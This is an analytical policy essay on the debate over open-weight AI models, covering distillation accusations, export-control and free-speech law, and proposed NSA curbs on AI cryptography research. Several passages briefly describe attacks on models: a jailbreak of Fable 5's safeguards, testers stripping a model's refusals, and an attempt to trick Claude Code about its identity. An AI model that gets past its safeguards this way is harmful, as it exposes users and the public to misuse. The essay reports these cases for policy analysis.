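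Much of what the alliance's members have contributed is software, not weights. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on standards for verifying an AI agent's identity. Hugging Face offers a file format that lets people load weights without the risk of running hidden code. IBM and Red Hat provide digitally signed patches, and Microsoft has a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and try to prove that the bugs are real. These tools make the alliance valuable for security, but they do little to support its argument against restricting weights, because most of them would also be useful to a company that used only closed models.

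Nvidia contributes open models, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Publishing them would be a bigger commitment than signing a letter, because SpaceXAI would be giving away a product it could have kept closed.

### Is it only business?

Critics can point out that nearly every major signatory of the letter stands to make or save money from open weights. Nvidia would sell more chips, start-ups would pay less for AI, and investors would earn higher returns. On this view, the letter describes these private benefits as American prosperity and sovereignty, and policymakers should treat it as lobbying.

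The letter is lobbying, but that does not make its arguments wrong. The other side has commercial interests too. Anthropic sells only closed models and would probably gain customers from a ban on cheap alternatives. Competition also benefits people who had no part in the letter, since a hospital that pays less for AI has more to spend on patients. OpenAI and Google signed even though, as Axios noted, cheap open models could reduce the profits of companies that sell closed ones. Their signing is only weak evidence of sincerity, because both companies signed under public pressure and promised nothing.

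The commercial motive matters more for some claims than for others. Companies know what they pay for AI and which models they use, so their evidence about costs deserves weight even when their predictions of ruin do not. They are less reliable judges of how much danger other people should accept, because the signatories would receive much of the benefit from open weights, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on people such as the bank customers whose data leaked in South Korea. Even a company that sincerely believes the risk is small may have little reason to look hard for evidence that it is large.

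## Who wants limits on open weights, and why

Supporters of limits on open weights are as mixed as the companies that oppose them, and few want to ban open-weight models altogether. Republican committee chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of government systems. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests and action against copying from closed models. Some biosecurity researchers want developers everywhere to hold back the most dangerous abilities. Critics of big technology companies distrust firms that release powerful products and leave others to deal with the harm.

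### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic had not signed the industry letter dated 24 July. On 27 July, it published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose severe repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army.

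His other fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. But he says that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks for other measures:

- The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should stop smuggling.
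- It should act against industrial-scale distillation of American models.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei agreed with the July letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The trial with 153 novices gives little support to the claim about weapons, but it tested models from mid-2025 and people with almost no laboratory experience.

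The proposed tests would apply equally to open and closed models, but would be harder for open-weight models to pass. A closed developer can fix a failure by adding a filter to its service. Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so a fair test has to assume that they will. Compulsory tests could therefore stop the most capable open releases even if no law mentioned open weights, although Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails.

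Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities, so Masnick overstates his case when he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. A better objection is that an American law would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai when they publish weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons out of self-interest, though so far this is only a hope.

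After a ban took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model out of service in June, The Next Web called the company inconsistent because its complaint sounded much like the case against banning Chinese models. The criticism is mostly wrong, because Amodei also opposes banning Chinese models. But the episode helps the case for open weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 per cent.

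### OpenAI's position

OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models before the July letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI's warnings were partly about distillation. A spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. OpenAI did not explain how the framework would work. The spokesperson also said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

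OpenAI then signed the letter. The signatories had asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, and OpenAI could agree to both requests without reversing itself. But its position is vaguer than Anthropic's. A national framework could mean a quick test before release or a licence that few open developers could get, and it is unclear from OpenAI's signature which it would support.

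### Researchers and critics of big technology companies

People who fear a catastrophe have less reason to care which country a model comes from. SecureBio's proposal to reserve models' riskiest biological abilities for verified researchers would apply equally to models from Reflection in the United States and Moonshot in China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses on Chinese systems. CNAS (2026) argues that these systems could harm the United States if the Chinese government uses them directly, or if they spread through open releases and low prices and make other countries dependent on China. It wants officials to judge the systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. This is sensible advice for a hospital deciding which attacks to prepare for, since a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. It is less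 useful for deciding whether to block a particular release, because an equally dangerous model may already be public.

People who worry about AI catastrophe do not always support limits on open weights. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (listed in Willison, 2026). They asked the government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, a request that covers closed models at least as much as open ones.

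Critics of big technology companies have been involved in the issue for longer. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Meta after copies of its LLaMA model had spread online. They thought Meta had been careless, warned that people could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment, and demanded an explanation.

The same distrust can also lead people to oppose limits on open weights, because limits would make customers more dependent on a few large, powerful developers of closed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". On the right, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, worries more about theft from American AI companies than about their power.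 Mahmood (2026), its AI policy director, told Congress in April that China lacked capital, talent and chips and so had to compete increasingly "through illegitimate means".

### The distillation dispute

Closed developers and China hawks are united in accusing Chinese AI companies of theft. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of about 670 exchanges per account may help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

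The three companies' shares of the total differed widely. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000, roughly 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. These counts do not measure how much each company gained, since a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful than a large set of routine ones.

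The White House made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused groups, mostly Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop noted that he did not say how the government knew.

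The fullest accusation came in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). CISA is the federal agency for cybersecurity. The three agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described several methods:

- The companies reached American models through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from.
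- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- They spread requests over many routes and switched automatically when a developer blocked one.
- They extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers.

MiniMax even tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

This detail makes large-scale, deceptive copying very likely, but parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August or September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it could not have used them for R1, which it released in January 2025. The list of models that Moonshot used also includes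 gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use and modify.

The agencies and outside analysts disagree about how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI risk, thought Claude's answers clearly contributed but were nowhere near the whole explanation. Neither had access to Moonshot's training data or the agencies' intelligence. But they had no shared interest in reaching this conclusion, and it fits with the fact that Moonshot trained a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, which takes a great deal of engineering that nobody can copy from a chatbot's answers.

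#### Ordinary practice

Defenders of open weights fear that rules against this copying will catch companies that have done nothing deceptive. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

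Lambert accepts that some Chinese companies break into or manipulate American services, and he wants to stop them. But in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he objected to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it would associate the abuse with a basic technique that universities and businesses need.

A ban on fake accounts and hidden proxies would cover most of the conduct the agencies described. A ban on training with another model's answers would also cover Musk's company, and perhaps a student who used replies from a paid subscription to train a small model. If the government treated distilled models as stolen property, the restriction could apply to an American start-up that had downloaded K3 and never contacted Anthropic. That would restrict many open-weight models without banning them all.

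Technical defences can also harm legitimate users. The agencies advise American developers to subtly change their models' answers when they suspect large-scale copying. This would make the copied data less useful, but a heavy user wrongly suspected of copying might get worse answers without knowing it.

### The House investigation of 20 November

In April, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of Michigan (Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino of New York (House Homeland Security Committee), began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They said in their opening announcement that decisions to use these models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", but in July they acknowledged that companies might choose them for their low cost and competitive performance (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's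 Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November, describes three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day and for summarising about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

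The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee present five findings. The supporting figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track because a download requires no contract or payment. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models.
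2. Price, customisation and near-frontier performance drive this use, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers, for about $500 million a year by one press estimate.
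4. China uses open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, with state money behind the effort, and its developers have begun to charge some large users.
5. The risks are growing. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Testers also cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

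The strongest evidence is on why companies choose these models, because some of it comes from the companies' own records. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The danger to customers' data seems smaller than the chairmen's language suggests. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

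The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, some from the same families that American companies use. This supports Amodei's worry about military AI, but it is weak evidence that the copies Airbnb uses are dangerous, because armies also use ordinary commercial software.

#### An American alternative

The chairmen make twelve recommendations, beginning with a national effort to build American open-weight models. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow exception process, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list.

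These proposals address dependence on China much better than misuse. An attacker could remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model too, so replacing Qwen with an American equivalent would do little about the danger in the fifth finding. On this point the chairmen are closer to Nvidia than to researchers who want dangerous models kept closed, whoever makes them. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, eleven days after the chairmen published, but it trailed the best Chinese model.

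### The Huawei comparison

Moolenaar and Garbarino compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Sharma (*Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026) reports that Congress first provided $1.9 billion and that the removal was still unfinished after six years.

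The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product, where it is harder to find than a radio on a tower. Composer 2 supports this. But for a business like DoorDash, replacing a model is far easier than rebuilding a telephone network. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model inside a larger system, and said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

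Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, argues that the comparison doesn't hold for a model's weights but does hold for everything around them. A country that has downloaded a model can keep it forever, and no supplier can switch it off. But the country also needs chips, cloud services, trained engineers and, before long, a better model. When Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI in 2025, the system was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. On this account, China gains power by supplying the next release, not by hiding something in the last one. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of Chinese spies using a backdoor in Huawei equipment.

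This version of the comparison is more convincing, but it applies mainly to countries choosing a whole system. An American company renting American servers can change models more freely, as long as it has a good alternative. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, does not trust companies to switch. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says they would "as always" ignore security to save money. If he is right, safer American models will also have to be cheap to compete.

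### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public instead protect established companies from competition. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, warned that greater scrutiny of open models could have this effect, and he accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The AI researcher Andrew Ng complained of intense "anti-open model lobbying" in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*.

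Amodei admits that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal". He points out that he described the same dangers six months earlier in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His fears therefore predate K3, though Anthropic already had a closed-model business to protect when he wrote the essay.

A company's willingness to accept costly rules is better evidence of its motives. The tests that Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic's own model, Claude. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would have required public reports and independent testing every six months, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Anthropic's choice is evidence that it does not only want to burden its rivals, but it is not decisive, because a large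 company can afford tests that might ruin a small one. The burden on small developers depends largely on whether a law exempts those whose models are not dangerous.

Amodei's other proposals are weaker evidence of his sincerity because they would require little sacrifice from Anthropic. Stricter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would lose the sales. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product. Anthropic could offer stronger evidence by publishing the weights of an old model that it had tested and found harmless, since Amodei calls such models a public good. It has not published any weights. This does not prove bad faith, because a company has no duty to give its products away.

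The developers' claims are easier to check than their motives. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which do not sell models, both found that GLM-5.3 had unusually strong hacking skills, so that claim does not depend on trusting Anthropic. The distillation claims depend more on companies that would gain from a crackdown, because those companies hold the account records. They could let an independent auditor examine the records, and researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with copied answers and one without, to measure how much the copying helps. Until this is done, the public evidence supports action against fraudulent accounts much better than it supports restrictions on models that may have been trained on answers obtained through them.

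## Export and free-speech law applied to model weights

The US government's main legal power over exports of commercial AI is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the act, which covers dual-use technology. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that BIS keeps a list of controlled items but can also restrict unlisted American items because of who will receive them or what they will be used for. She found that the few existing controls on AI software covered only niche closed models.

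### One model in three states

If an American company sends a model's weights from its servers in California to its London office, that is an export. Giving a copy to a French engineer in California who has only a work visa is a deemed export to France. Neither usually needs a licence, because the weights of general-purpose models are not on the Commerce Control List. The company would need a licence to send the weights to an embargoed country or to someone who would use them to develop weapons, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told it in writing that one was required.

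The company then sells access to the model. A customer in Paris types a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay in California. The export rules were written for items that leave the country and for technology or source code disclosed to foreigners, and this customer receives neither the weights nor the code. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself subject to the rules. An answer could still be an export if it contained controlled technology, such as the design of a restricted machine tool.

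Finally, the company publishes the weights. The publication exclusion takes them outside the rules, as long as people who download them are free to pass them on. The exclusion exists so that nobody needs a licence to publish a textbook or a scientific paper. It is an odd fit for a dangerous model, because the company faces the most control over weights it keeps secret and almost none over weights it gives to everybody, including foreign armies.

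BIS could try to deny weights the exclusion for published information without a new law, as the Commerce Department did with encryption software in 1996. Developers would then have to check who was downloading their models. An article on Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The second point is hard to rebut because an export rule does not stop an American criminal from downloading an American model.

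Before BIS lists an emerging technology, the 2018 act requires it to consider how far foreigners have developed the technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. All three factors count against a control on open weights while the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Cremean also argues that courts will usually uphold the government's export decisions, so the requirement may do more to restrain careful officials than to help people who sue.

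### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, added model weights to the Commerce Control List. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That threshold was high at the time, since Meta had used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

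The entry did not cover published weights, whatever their size. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, because BIS reasoned that an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. It exempted closed models made by further training a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

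| Example | Training operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, stronger than any published one | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| Closed model, weaker than the best published one | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| Closed model, stronger than any published one | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| Published model | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No |

BIS said that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks, so it had not promised a permanent exemption. While the exemptions lasted, every better open-weight model would have exempted more closed ones as well. If BIS had measured power by Sebastian Raschka's index, the entry would by early December 2026 have covered only unreleased models and closed models released in the previous three months.

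Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told BIS staff not to enforce it. The Commerce Department's stated reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

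Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a much broader control on two closed models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered the company's own employees who were not citizens.

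Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available. A US official later confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them across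 a wide range of hacking tasks, though it doubted that any model could resist every jailbreak.

This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake in the dispute, and officials may have known more than they showed the company. But the government published no evidence of a greater danger. If the demonstration was the government's only evidence, an order covering every foreigner in the world was far out of proportion.

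According to Just Security, the order most likely rested on Commerce's power to "inform" a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends these letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreign national. The reported concern was also software flaws, which fit poorly with a power meant for weapons of mass destruction, though Commerce may have relied on another of its powers.

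Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. This became less likely when the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*).

On 30 June Commerce terminated the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It had lasted eighteen days.

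Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the damage to trust will outlast the order. A Japanese developer, Sakana, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. They say neither was a coincidence. But building a model takes longer than two days, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the release dates.

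Their argument about the rule's effect inside American laboratories is stronger. They say up to 70 per cent of technical staff there were born abroad. Many of these people are now citizens or permanent residents and would have kept their access, but a developer that has to lock out even a fifth of its engineers will struggle to fix the model the government is worried about. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned developers and their customers that they may need ways to check users' nationality.

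### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department withdrew the order before any court ruled on whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export. Lawyers had begun arguing about this question within days of the order, and the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog discussed it in June.

The case for Commerce is that export controls would be nearly useless if they stopped a foreign spy agency from receiving the weights of Mythos 5 but let it rent the model by the hour. An agency that can ask the model unlimited questions gets much of the benefit of having the weights. A model's answers can also disclose controlled technology, and the developer cannot know in advance which ones will.

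The case against rests on what the rules cover. The customer gets text, while the model stays where it was. BIS had told cloud companies for years that supplying computing power was not an export, and businesses had relied on that advice. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in 2024 to bring remote access under the export law, which its supporters would hardly have needed if the law already covered it. And if using a program on an American server is always an export of the program, then so is a Canadian's use of an American tax calculator. (It would not need a licence, but BIS could demand one by letter.)

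The second case seems stronger for ordinary customers. Commerce had a stronger legal position on Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who could access the weights themselves, because giving them the weights is a standard example of a deemed export. An order limited to the weights would have needed no new legal theory, but it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using the jailbreak.

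### Are weights speech?

If BIS stopped applying the publication exclusion to weights, developers would argue that requiring a licence to publish them violates the First Amendment. They would cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*, encryption cases in which appeals judges treated source code as speech, though only *Junger* remains precedent. Both cases concerned text that programmers write and other programmers can read.

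In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher reasoned that source code deserved protection because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely to one another. That reasoning does not apply to model weights, which a computer sets during training and nobody reads. Someone who looked at one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights every second would need about 89,000 years to get through the file, and would learn almost nothing from it. Almost everyone who downloads K3 wants to run it. Judge Nelson made much the same point about encryption code in his dissent, and it is far stronger for weights.

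The best reply to the objection that people cannot read weights is that the First Amendment protects much that people cannot read unaided. Nobody can read a record's groove, but the government could not require a licence to press one. Weights also carry information that researchers exchange and study with software, for example to learn where a model stores knowledge about viruses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech even in a form meant for machines.

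The comparison with records is imperfect, however, because a record player reproduces a performance that somebody chose to record, while a model produces answers that its developer never wrote or saw and may disapprove of. The researcher's claim is therefore probably the strongest, since it does not depend on treating the model's future answers as the developer's message. It would protect a scientist who shares weights with colleagues better than a company that wants to distribute a product.

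No court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. The nearest ruling came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's suicide go ahead. Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech. This early decision by one trial judge does not settle whether chatbot output is speech, let alone whether weights are.

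#### What would follow if they were

Even if a court accepted that model weights are speech, it could still uphold limits on publishing them. In *Corley*, the judges treated code as protected speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock copy-protected DVDs. A court could apply the same reasoning to a limit on weights that help build biological weapons. The government would have to show that the danger is real and that the rule reduces it without restricting much more speech than necessary.

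In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, saying that posting them online was an unlicensed export. The group sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the rule during the lawsuit because the files could never be recalled if the government later won. The court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional, and the government settled in 2018. Published model weights cannot be recalled either, so a developer that challenged a licence rule in court might have to keep its model closed for years while the case continued.

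The government would have the most trouble showing that a licence rule works. If K3 is already on hard drives around the world, a judge may ask what stopping a weaker American model would achieve. A licensing scheme with no deadlines and no quick court review would also face the objections that succeeded in *Bernstein* for a few months.

Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, could not bring such a claim. But Americans have a right to receive material from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a limit on the delivery of communist publications. The government would cite the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The main justification was that the app collected Americans' data. An American company that runs K3 on its own server need not send any data to China, so the precedent applies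 better to a hosted Chinese service than to a downloaded file.

### Chips, rented computing and hosting

Officials can avoid most of these arguments by controlling something other than the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

Chips are the most obvious target for export controls. They are physical, few companies make the best ones, and nobody argues that a processor is speech. Graylin and Rosenwasser nevertheless call the chip controls "a cautionary tale", because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tighter limits. They add that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. These figures show that the controls did not stop China from catching up,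 but they don't show that the controls had no effect. Traffic depends on price as well as quality, and nobody knows how good Moonshot's K3 would have been if the company could have bought any chip it wanted.

Chinese companies had also got round the limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for the chip, not the computing service, so BIS does not have to claim that renting a computer is an export.

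*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Moonshot may find other chips, but if the forecast is roughly right, the rule would delay dangerous open-weight models by more than any publication rule could, because Washington cannot stop Moonshot from publishing.

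A limit on computing power affects only models that do not exist yet. For models that are already public, officials can turn to the companies that host them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government drop export controls that miss their aims and focus instead on firms that provide access to models. Like the start-ups' hosting proposal, this works best for models as large as K3, but a serious attacker would have good reason to run a smaller one on their own hardware.

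Hosting rules can also target models by country of origin. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Sanctions would frighten cloud companies, but they also raise a speech problem. The law behind most sanctions does not let the president block "informational materials" from abroad, and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. Sanctions on Chinese models would raise the question of whether model weights count as informational materials.

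### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. The US order of June, by contrast, covered such hosted access.

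The two countries are closer on publication. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

The exemption means that the draft would not affect copies of K3 or GLM-5.3, but it might affect future releases. If a developer needs even a simplified licence before publishing a new model, Beijing could hold back one it thought too dangerous or too valuable to give away. Americans who rely on Chinese open weights could then lose access to new models even if Washington did not restrict them. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

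### The NSA and research on code-breaking

In December 2026 the US government was also considering controls on what AI companies may study. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weakened "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, but that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

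Anthropic (2026) gave more detail three days later in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies were withholding their methods and adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop such attacks.

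Then came a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, which appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA had shown AI companies a set of possible rules:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Developers would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
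- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.

The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant the rules to be mandatory or who would enforce them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's right to decide, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". A day earlier, his company's joint statement had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. These views are in tension, though a person can hold both.

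Most of the public reaction was hostile. Geller (2026) found in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts warned the controls would harm national security. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian said foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some non-American cryptographers faced the prospect that the government would classify their own work and bar them from seeing it.

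In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) compared the plan to the Clipper chip. He also recalled that the NSA had influenced an official standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. This history is a good reason to worry about the first look. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might be tempted to use a flaw before telling anyone to fix it. There is no evidence that it plans to do so here, and it did issue a public warning.

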